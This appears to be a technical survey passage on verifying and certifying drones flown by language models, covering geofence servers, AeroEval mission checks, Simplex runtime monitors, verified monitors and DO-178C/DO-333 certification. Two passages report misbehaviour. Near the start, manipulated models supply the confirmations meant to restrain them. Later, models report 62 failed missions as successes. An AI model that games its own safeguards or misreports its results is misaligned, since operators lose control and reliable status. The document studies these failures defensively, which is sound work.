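In general, a safeguard does not restrain a model that can satisfy it without anyone's help. Ramos Silva and Burke propose a confirmation, such as a button for the operator, which the model can neither read nor write, but they have not built it.

A model checker would not necessarily have found this flaw. Suppose that an engineer had written

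`G (dangerousCommand → validConfirmation)`

The flawed design satisfies this formula, because the manipulated models did supply valid confirmations. The intended property was closer to

`G (dangerousCommand → operatorApproved)`

and this one fails. The checker can tell the two designs apart only if someone has thought about who is confirming.

The evidence for the geofence is fairly good. The researchers flew the out-of-bounds mission through an older server with no fence, and the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials. With the fence, 62 of 62 trials ended in refusal, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5% if the trials are treated as a random sample. A proof would be stronger evidence, and it is feasible because the fence is a short deterministic program, a kind that now takes much less work to verify. Nobody has proved the fence correct yet. The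 proof would have to cover paths as well as destinations, since a straight line between two points inside an L-shaped fence can pass outside it.

The proof would be useful in practice because testing exposed defects in the safety code itself, including a ceiling check that could have hidden a breach of the fence. The team fixed the defects, but the same people wrote the code, the tests and the attacks.

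#### Safe but unsuccessful flights

The server can refuse bad commands, but completing a mission still depends on the model issuing good ones. On the six routine missions, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of their trials on one autopilot and seven did on the other. One mission required the model to hover for about ten seconds, which the original scoring ignored. With the hover counted, only one model reached 90% on the first autopilot and three did on the second. A model can let time pass only by calling another function, so it has no reliable way to wait. The pass rates are also slightly too high, because the team reran some failed trials after fixing faults but did not replace any passes.

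Of the 124 trials that failed, the model reported 62 as successes. In 23 of those, the server had sent a true but easily misread message, usually "success" when the autopilot had accepted a movement command but the drone had not yet moved. The nuclear-store robot's agent similarly treated a command as its result. In another 34 of the 62, nothing the server sent supported the claim of success. An operator should therefore take mission status from the flight records.

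A script with no language model passed all the routine and safety missions it flew on the first autopilot, and did the same on the second after the team fixed its server. A language model is useful when nobody can write the script in advance. In one mission, the model had to use a map service to find the nearest hospital, fly there and return, and it succeeded in 37 of 51 trials.

### Checking a generated mission before take-off

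A language model can also write the whole mission as a program, which leaves time to examine it on the ground. Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, put each program through a series of checks:

1. A parser looks for errors in syntax.
2. The next check looks for calls to functions that the drone does not have.
3. A language model compares the program with the request, for example to see whether a delivery omits a stop.
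4. The program flies in a simulator.
5. A trajectory validator examines the flight. It compares the path with a reference if there is one. Otherwise, a language model judges altitude, coverage, clearance from obstacles and so on.

If a check fails, the generating model gets a description of the fault and writes a new program, which starts again at the first check.

On 20 navigation tasks, AeroEval raised the number of successes from 11 to 19. The harder test used five types of mission, each run ten times:

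| Mission | Successes without AeroEval | Successes with AeroEval |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to several places | 2 | 10 |
| Farm survey | 1 | 8 |
| Cable inspection | 9 | 10 |
| Radio tower inspection | 0 | 6 |
| Search and track | 5 | 10 |
| Total out of 50 | 17 | 44 |

With at most three rewrites, the success rate was 44% with only the checks on the program text, 56% with only the trajectory validator, and 88% with both. Of 293 programs, 103 passed all the text checks but then failed in simulation or on their trajectory. Without the trajectory validator, for instance, the delivery program flew into a building in eight of ten runs.

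The 88% is less impressive than it looks, because Astu and colleagues count a run as a success whenever AeroEval accepts a program, even if the trajectory validator has missed a fault. Experts judged 15 flights and rejected 12, and the validator accepted three of those 12. With so few cases, its true rate of false acceptance could be from about 5% to 57%. Rewriting increases the risk, since the validator could wrongly accept each new faulty program. If the rate is 25% and the mistakes are independent, the validator will accept at least one of four faulty programs 68% of the time.

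Much of this looks avoidable. The language model judges clearance from a list of coordinates and a written description of the obstacles, but an ordinary program can calculate it. A recorded flight is a finite trace, so a program can also test a formula such as `G (altitude ≤ limit)` on it directly. The language model would then have to judge only what nobody has managed to formalise.

After an expert reviewed them, three accepted programs also flew one mission each on a small real drone, and all three missions succeeded. Astu and colleagues say that acceptance is not a formal guarantee. It covers one mission in one simulated place, and the wind during a real flight may differ from the simulation.

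### Handing over to a simpler controller

Some dangers appear only in flight. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable one. A runtime monitor switches to the simple controller when the vehicle approaches an unsafe region. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the purpose is to limit what the learned controller may do, not to make it verifiable.

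This design suits model checking well because the engineer can let the learned controller issue any command, as with the air-taxi copilot's six learned decisions, and model only the monitor, the safe controller and the vehicle's motion. The result then holds for any network, including later replacements.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the safe controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used two kinds of rule. For a pendulum balanced upright, they estimated the set of states from which the safe controller can recover, and the monitor has to switch before the pendulum leaves that set. For a small rover, whose hazards could not all be written as equations, they set an envelope that can limit speed and distance to obstacles. The safe controller prevented faults in both systems. They ran the neural network in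 a separate partition from the monitor, much like the helicopter's camera software, partly because the network's response times vary. If the network misses a deadline, the safe controller can take over.

A monitor can also watch the network instead of the vehicle. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* adds a guard to one version of the TaxiNet model. The guard tests the network's internal activity on each image and aborts after a set number of consecutive failed tests. PRISM then calculates the probabilities of an abort and of an error. An engineer needs both, because a guard could prevent every error simply by aborting every time.

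#### A time budget for the switch

Suppose that a language model is flying a quadcopter straight towards a geofence at 10 metres per second. The safe controller can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. The delays here are invented but plausible:

| Stage | Longest time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the monitor's next check | 0.5 s | 5 m |
| Lag in the position estimate | 0.3 s | 3 m |
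| Switching controllers | 0.2 s | 2 m |
| Braking to a stop | 4.0 s | 20 m |
| Total | 5.0 s | 30 m |

The basic rule is

`detection delay + manoeuvre time < time to violation`

The first three rows add up to a detection delay of 1 second, and the manoeuvre takes 4 seconds. The monitor must therefore switch while the drone is still more than 5 seconds from the fence, which is 50 metres at its present speed. The table shows that 30 metres would be enough. The time-based rule is more cautious because it treats the drone as if it kept its full speed while braking. An engineer who doesn't have room for the extra 20 metres can use the distances in the table instead.

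The budget also shows which delays matter. Ramos Silva and Burke's server takes about 0.12 milliseconds to check a command, during which this drone moves about a millimetre. But when the server supervises a mission itself, it checks the vehicle only about every two seconds. Using that interval in the first row raises the stopping distance from 30 to 45 metres. If stopping required a decision from the language model, a typical turn of up to 3.1 seconds would add another 31 metres. A model's turn has no upper limit, so no distance would be certain to be enough.

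After the drone has stopped, the monitor may return control to the language model, which may steer the drone toward the fence again. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between controllers can itself make a system unstable. One remedy is to use different thresholds for taking and returning control. For example, the monitor might switch to the safe controller 50 metres from the fence and return control to the language model only once the safe controller has flown the drone inward until it is 80 metres away.

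### Checking the monitor

A monitor that fails silently is worse than none, because people rely on it. NASA writes some of its monitors in Copilot, a language unrelated to the air-taxi copilot. An engineer describes the condition to watch for, and Copilot generates a program in C, a language common in flight software. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool built to prove that the C program does what the description requires.

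Their teaching example is a thermostat. It averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on if the average is below 18°C, and turns it off if the average is above 21°C. The description treats the temperatures as an endless sequence, whereas the C program keeps only five in memory and overwrites the oldest. CopilotVerifier has to prove three things:

- The description and the program begin with the same five values, which here are all 19.5.
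- If their values match before a step, they match after it, whatever the new temperature is.
- At every step, both give the same command to the heating, or neither gives one.

The tool checks only the start and one general step, which together cover a run of any length. The general step produces 44 conditions, 30 of which concern whether the program stays within its own memory. An automatic solver proves each condition.

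CopilotVerifier found several bugs in Copilot. One generated program gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of the 0 in its description. The tool also verified a monitor that warns when two aircraft are too close or soon will be, and the main proof took less than a second.

The NASA Langley Research Center has flown verified monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supplied the proof as evidence that the monitors could fly safely on the same vehicle. Evidence that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory came from randomised tests and measurements rather than proof.

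The proof also assumes that the Clang compiler translates the C program correctly. CopilotVerifier analyses an unoptimised version of the program, although users may install an optimised one. It does not examine the function that responds to a warning, so the proof still holds if that function does nothing.

The proof also does not establish that the description is right. Suppose an engineer wants a warning at 500 feet and enters the limit in metres, as 152, but the aircraft supplies distances in feet. The verified monitor will give no warning until the other aircraft is 152 feet away. A verified monitor therefore still needs testing, and simulated encounters would reveal this error quickly.

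#### False readings

A correct monitor can still receive false data. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines whether a monitor can evaluate its switching condition when an attacker corrupts its measurements. In the geofence example, if an attacker shifts the reported GPS position 60 metres inward, the drone will cross the fence before the monitor reacts, even with the cautious 50-metre rule.

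A margin for ordinary GPS error does not limit an attacker, so the monitor also needs a second source, such as an inertial unit, and a rule for switching to a safe manoeuvre when the two disagree. Flying home depends on the position estimate, which is no longer reliable, but braking to a hover needs only a good estimate of the drone's own motion, which the inertial unit can supply for a few seconds.

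## Building the case for certification

To approve an autonomous aircraft, a regulator has to accept evidence about the whole system, including the mission agent, the sensors and any runtime monitor. A proof about the agent counts towards approval only if the rules allow it as evidence, and most of those rules are written for systems in which a person makes the decisions.

### The machine and the pilot

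Civil regulators approve a crewed aircraft and its crew separately. The manufacturer receives a type certificate by showing that the design, including its software, meets airworthiness standards. Pilots earn licences through written exams, medical checks and test flights with an examiner.

Airworthiness standards contain little about a pilot's decisions because pilot licensing covers them. A manufacturer has to show that the brakes can stop the aircraft, but not that anyone will apply them when a controller says "hold position". Neither system fully covers a mission agent, which is part of the machine but does part of the pilot's job. The agent could take an examiner's flight test, but passing would be weaker evidence of competence than it is for a person. An examiner who watches a person handle three emergencies well can expect reasonable behaviour in a fourth, whereas a program may have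 no plan for the fourth.

One remedy is to work out what each rule about pilots is for. AVweb's *ASTM Publishes White Paper On UAS Airworthiness Standards* reports that ASTM International, a standards body, has published a guide to doing this for designers of highly automated aircraft. For example, a rule that the pilot must be able to see a low-fuel warning could become a rule that the agent must receive the warning and act on it.

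The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has mostly relied on flight tests for small drones. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) sets out the FAA's terms for Wing's Hummingbird, a 15-pound delivery drone that makes many decisions on board, so that one pilot can supervise up to 20. Wing must fly the drone in all the conditions for which it wants approval, at the highest ratio of aircraft to pilots. Any loss of control, or any landing outside the agreed sites, counts as a failure and may reset the accumulated flight hours to zero. The FAA "does not expect analytical evaluation to be part of this process".

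That is reasonable for a 15-pound drone, and the tests cover motors, sensors and software together, which a proof about the agent cannot do. But like all flight trials, they provide little evidence about rare events.

A model checker would suit at least one of the criteria, which requires the drone to carry out a predetermined safe action immediately if the radio link fails. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted Wing to describe every action the drone could then take, until it had no options left. The FAA replied that its criteria already covered the concern. A model checker could list these actions by collecting every state that the drone's decision software can reach after the link fails.

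### DO-178C and its levels

Software for larger aircraft usually has to follow DO-178C. According to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, the first version dates from 1981 and the current one from 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only one, to show that software meets the regulations. A developer who chooses it must follow every part of it that applies.

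Under DO-178C, developers turn system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into a design with low-level requirements, then into source code and finally into the executable program. At each stage they verify the result against the previous one. They also record the links, so an auditor can trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves and forward to the test that exercises it.

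The amount of work depends on what could happen if the software failed:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
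| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

Suppose the program contains the instruction "if the aircraft has clearance and the path is free, taxi". A single test is enough to execute every statement, provided the aircraft taxis. Level B also needs a test in which the aircraft does not taxi. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the clearance missing and one with only the path blocked. An agent that could taxi a passenger aircraft onto an occupied runway would probably be Level A, unless something independent of the agent could prevent the accident.

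DO-178C is a standard for building software that meets its requirements, but it does not supply those requirements. If nobody has written down that the aircraft needs clearance to taxi, an agent that ignores clearances could meet all 71 of the standard's objectives. This matters more for a mission agent than for a fuel gauge, because much of what pilots do has never been written as a requirement for a machine.

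### What a proof can replace

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, explains how a developer can use mathematical analysis as evidence. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises it in Europe, along with DO-330, which covers software tools. In *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, a talk on the draft, Joyce (2011) described the standard for such evidence as "at least as good as" the conventional approach.

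A proof can replace a review in which people check requirements, a design or code for contradictions and omissions. It can also replace some tests. In either case, the developer has to show three things about the method.

- The notation has an exact mathematical meaning. Temporal logic does. Soar's developers never published such a definition, so anyone who wants credit for checking a Soar agent has to supply one.
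- The method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. The air-taxi translator, which dropped ties between operators, would fail this test for an agent whose operators can tie.
- Every assumption is written down and justified. "The pilot always answers" needs evidence, such as simulator trials, or the developer has to remove it.

The tools need evidence too. DO-330 sets its strictest requirements for tools that can put an error into the aircraft, such as a program that generates flight code. A model checker can only fail to find an error, so it falls into a more lenient class. The requirements rise if the developer uses its result to skip some other check. The developer then states what the tool should do and tests that it does. A translator that produces the model checker's input needs the same treatment, since one that declares the air brake as an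 integer can make every property appear to hold.

Proof cannot replace all testing. A proof about source code does not cover errors introduced by the compiler, so the developer must either test the executable program or show that compilation preserves the proven property. Some tests must also run on the aircraft's own computer, because the proof does not cover that computer's timing, memory or connections to other equipment.

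Replacing tests of code against requirements with proofs is also difficult. Measuring how much code the tests exercise is useful partly because unexercised code can reveal a missing requirement. Without those tests, DO-333 requires other evidence that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows and no code without a purpose. Miller and colleagues said nobody had a way to measure whether a list of properties was complete. Completeness may be achievable for a geofence, whose function can be described in a few sentences, but the Liverpool group did not claim it for their 15 rules of airmanship. For a mission agent, proofs are therefore more likely to replace reviews and supplement tests than to replace tests.

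NASA expected developers to need more guidance than DO-333 gives. In 2012, it commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to help both applicants and the authorities that judge their evidence. The study produced NASA's *DO 333 case studies*.

### One claim, from the tower to the wheels

Suppose a developer wants to show that the agent never taxis without clearance. The Liverpool group's Gwendolen agent satisfied `G (B taxiing → B taxiClearance)`, but this formula only relates the agent's belief that it is taxiing to its belief that it has clearance. A case for a regulator has to connect the controller's decision to the movement of the aircraft.

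The requirement might be "The agent does not command the aircraft to taxi until the tower has cleared this aircraft for this taxi." This wording excludes clearances meant for another aircraft or left over from an earlier flight. Withdrawn clearances need a separate requirement, because a controller may cancel a clearance just as the aircraft starts to move, and the agent cannot act on the cancellation until it receives it.

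With AJPF's operators for beliefs (B), the agent's last action (A) and the simulated surroundings (P), the requirements become:

`G (A taxi → B taxiClearance)`

`G (B taxiClearance → P clearanceSent)`

`G (B withdrawn → (¬newRound U A hold))`

If the first two formulas hold, then whenever the agent's latest command is to taxi, the simulated controller has sent a clearance for that taxi. The third requires the agent to send a `hold` command before its next round of polling. The formulas also constrain the order of the agent's steps. After a withdrawal, for example, the agent has to send `hold` before it deletes its belief in the clearance, or the first formula briefly fails.

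The whole argument then looks like this:

| Step | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Pilots, controllers and the regulator approve the wording | It omits something, such as a clearance that covers only part of the route |
| Formulas | Someone translates them back into English, and a pilot compares them with the requirement | `clearanceSent` has the wrong definition |
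| Model | The agent's own program, with a simulated controller who can grant, delay, refuse or withdraw clearance at any time | The simulated controller never sends a garbled message |
| Check | All three formulas hold, and the checker finds an error that the engineer plants on purpose | AJPF has a fault |
| Match between model and code | The program that AJPF checked is the one that flies, and gives the same results on the aircraft's computer | The aircraft runs it on a different Java virtual machine |
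| **Sensor assumptions (weakest link)** | Radio trials show that the agent receives a clearance only when the tower has sent one to this aircraft | The agent accepts another aircraft's clearance, or a forged one |
| Remaining tests | On a real taxiway, the aircraft stays still until the agent commands it to move, and stops when told | The tests miss a rare fault in the brakes or wiring |

The engineer rules out trivial success by confirming that `G ¬A taxi` and `G ¬B withdrawn` both fail. The engineer can plant the error by deleting the guard that makes the agent wait for clearance, which should make the first formula fail.

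The sensor assumptions are the weakest part of the case because no proof supports them and an error in them undermines every other part. If the tower clears "Speedbird 215" and the radio unit of Speedbird 251 mistakenly reports a clearance, Speedbird 251's agent will taxi, as it was programmed to do. When controllers give instructions by voice, the unit that turns speech into a message is likely to be a neural network, which brings back the problems of learned components.

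Even a low error rate adds up across a fleet. Suppose that the unit wrongly reports a clearance once in every 100,000 taxis, and that the fleet taxis 500 times a day. An aircraft will then move without clearance about once every 200 days. Pilots guard against this by repeating the clearance to the controller, and the agent can do the same. If the controller catches nine in ten wrong readbacks, and the agent waits long enough for a correction, the interval grows to about five and a half years. This requires changing the agent so that it waits after its readback, adding a fourth formula, and making an assumption about how carefully a busy controller listens.

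A different agent could have a different weakest part of the case. For a Soar agent that a research tool has translated into nuXmv, the match between model and code would be a serious candidate.

### A collision-avoidance system built to Level B

Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, applied most of this process to a larger example. Their software detects other aircraft, identifies which are threats, ranks them and commands the drone to avoid the most serious one. They based it on requirements from a NASA project and aimed for Level B.

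Zrelli and colleagues wrote the requirements in Alloy, a language whose tool searches for counterexamples among all cases up to a chosen size. One search found a case where the system had identified a threat but never manoeuvred. One requirement omitted when a manoeuvre should begin, and another omitted which threat came first if there were several. They rewrote both so that the drone manoeuvres for every threat unless a more urgent one takes priority. Under this wording, the drone could still turn away from the nearer aircraft and towards another, so a further property should cover the manoeuvre's combined effect on all threats.

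After the repair, the tool found no counterexample and reported that the claim "may be valid". This caution is appropriate because the search allowed at most five of each kind of object and used four-bit integers, which run from −8 to 7. The result therefore does not establish that the claim holds with six threats, and any distances in the model could only roughly represent feet or metres. Zrelli and colleagues treat the result as confirming that the requirements meet several DO-178C objectives. The method clearly worked for finding mistakes in requirements, but under DO-333 a developer could present the result as proof only for cases within those limits, or with a separate argument that larger cases add nothing new.

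For the later stages, they used SPIN to check the design, generated code from design models, and measured which statements and decisions their tests exercised. They did not fully carry out the integration phase, in which the finished parts run together, so the last row of the taxi example's table is incomplete. The project is good evidence that formal analysis fits into the early stages of DO-178C, where mistakes are cheapest to fix, but weaker evidence about whether a regulator would accept the finished system.

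### Reactions, rules and principles

In DO-178C, a rule about holding a heading and a rule about giving way are both simply requirements. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose treating them differently. They divide an autonomous system into layers for reactions, rules and principles, and discuss how to certify each. The framework is general, with case studies from seven fields. Applied to an unmanned aircraft, it gives a regulator a different task at each layer:

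| Layer | Example | The regulator's task |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions: fast responses and feedback control | The flight control system holds a heading in gusts | Apply existing engineering standards, with tests and simulation |
| Rules: specific written instructions | The agent turns right for head-on traffic | State which rules bind the agent, precisely enough for someone to check them |
| Principles: general aims, with priorities among them | The agent breaks the rule because there is a hillside to the right | Decide which aims come first, and when the agent may depart from a rule |

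Certifying the bottom layer is familiar work. Model checking helps most with the middle layer, where certification resembles a pilot's written exam. The top layer is the hardest to certify because regulators have so far left its decisions to the pilot's judgement and examined them only after something went wrong.

The reason for an action can matter as much as the action. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has a false belief about the limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. The first needs better information. Whether the second has done anything wrong is a legal question that a developer cannot settle with a better formula, and they note that German law at the time did not allow speeding even to save a life. Because a BDI agent records its beliefs and goals, an investigator can tell the two cases apart.

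They also write that nobody can yet turn written standards into formal specifications for a checking tool. That claim seems too strong for the Rules of the Air, since Liu wrote sixty of them as formulas by hand. It is more accurate for standards that depend on undefined words.

When the FAA proposed its criteria for Wing's drone, it explained that a landing should be one that "always stays well clear" of people and obstacles. Wing and three industry groups objected that no test could demonstrate "always" and that nobody had defined "well clear". The FAA answered that the absolute words only emphasised the limits of the tests, and that it would define "well clear" by a volume of space around the aircraft. A proof can support "always", which tests cannot, but it also needs "well clear" to be defined. The ambiguity is therefore in the rule, and writing the rule as a formula reveals it early,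 as the Alloy search did for the two unclear requirements.

### Doubts about the model and the regulator

A regulator may also object, correctly, that a model is not an aircraft. The Liverpool group's model overstated the separation between two aircraft even after they corrected it. But test flights can also differ from the aircraft's future flights, and a simulator is itself a model. Model checking under DO-333 has the advantage that the developer must list the assumptions that connect the proof to the aircraft, so an inspector can ask for a trial of each. This argument is much weaker when the list is long or nobody has tried to refute the assumptions. A regulator could reasonably refuse credit for a proof about distances until flight tests had confirmed the assumed turn rate and sensor range.

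Another objection is that few regulators have staff who can read temporal logic. Regulators don't need to follow the search, but they must judge whether the formulas match the rules and whether the assumptions are plausible. Plain-English versions of the formulas and assumptions help with both. The search is hard to audit because a checker that finds no violation leaves no counterexample to replay. A developer can repeat the check with a second, independently written tool, or use one that produces a proof for a small proof checker to confirm. Neither method helps if the agency has no one who can ask why the agent's radio unit is missing from the model, so answering this objection also requires money and training.

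### Software that changes after approval

Developers must already work out what an ordinary software update affects and verify those parts again. Model checking suits this fairly well, since rerunning a check takes little human effort. If each of the Liverpool agent's 23 properties took as long to check as the corrected fuel check did, checking them all would take just under two days.

Systems that learn in flight are harder to certify. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, explain that safety rules depend on people being able to specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation, which may not be possible for a system that adapts. The FAA sponsored the study but did not adopt it as policy. At the time, adaptive systems had guided missiles and run industrial plants, but civil aviation had not used them. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded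 that deciding how DO-178C applies is extremely difficult for adaptive systems in general, but possible for a particular one. They went through the standard's objectives for one adaptive controller and recorded how its adaptation affected each.

Pyrgies was more optimistic. *Towards DO-178C Certification of Adaptive Learning UAV Agents* (2020) outlines a doctoral project on a drone that would neutralise rogue drones near civil airports. Its agent, designed with a cognitive architecture, would learn from experience. Pyrgies claimed that the agent could be certified under the existing DO-178C process using a qualified tool, model-based development and formal methods. The plan was to build the agent, test it in the field and finish by the end of 2022.

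As with Soar's learned rules, the difficulty is deciding when to check new rules. A qualified tool on board could check each one before the agent uses it, but the tool would then be part of the safety case. A single proof covering everything the agent could learn, as with the air-taxi copilot's 64 possible sets of warnings, fits DO-178C much better, because the approved software then includes all its later variations. However, an agent that has to outwit unfamiliar drones may need to learn more than anyone can describe in advance. The paper is a research plan, so it supports trying the route but does not show that a regulator would accept it.

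### The rules in December 2026

#### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

The most important pending change in the United States is Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025. The agency missed the 7 December 2026 deadline for the final version, which had been under government review since July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

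The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* explains that, under the proposal, drones of up to 1,320 pounds would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead develop and test them to standards that industry bodies agree on and the FAA accepts. Each certified operator would have a supervisor and flight coordinators, none of whom would need a pilot's certificate. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups complained that this rules out direct control by a pilot, because coordinators would give high-level commands to automated systems. Software would therefore do more of the pilot's job, and fewer people with a pilot's training would be there to notice its mistakes.

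Industry standards will largely determine whether a proof receives any credit under Part 108. Manufacturers would declare that their own aircraft comply, and Ernst, in *The Fine Print of Part 108*, asks who would validate those declarations. Formal analysis could partly answer this question, since an outsider can rerun a check if the manufacturer supplies the model, the formulas and the assumptions.

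The right-of-way rules would also change. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but in some airspace, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to yield to drones. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) lists exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. If a crewed aircraft's transmitter failed without the pilot's knowledge, the pilot and the drone's agent would each expect the other to yield, and both would continue. A model that includes what each side believes would expose this case. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast, which would remove the conflict but require better sensors.

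#### Learned components

DO-178C suits software that people write from requirements, and a trained neural network has no line of code for each requirement. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning treats formal methods as an optional way to verify a trained model, and the agency began consulting on rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint group in 2019 to write an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard is limited to models that finish learning before the aircraft flies, so it would not solve the problem of Pyrgies's drone.

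DO-333 is still the clearest way to earn certification credit for a proof, but it applies to conventional code. A developer whose drone uses a neural network to recognise aircraft could therefore seek credit for proofs about the agent, the geofence and the runtime monitor, but would need other evidence for the network.

#### Military aircraft

Military services generally approve their own aircraft. The US handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C (2014), accepts analysis alongside tests and inspections, which permits model checking but does not require it. Britain's Defence Standard 00-55 of 1997 required formal specification and proof for safety-critical software, but the Ministry of Defence later moved to standards that let developers choose their own evidence.

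This flexibility lets developers of uncrewed combat aircraft use proofs where they help most, such as rechecking the mission software after each update, but a rushed programme can also leave them out. Airworthiness approval covers whether the aircraft is safe to fly, so even a complete case would not show that its agent fires only when it should. That evidence belongs to the separate review under Directive 3000.09.
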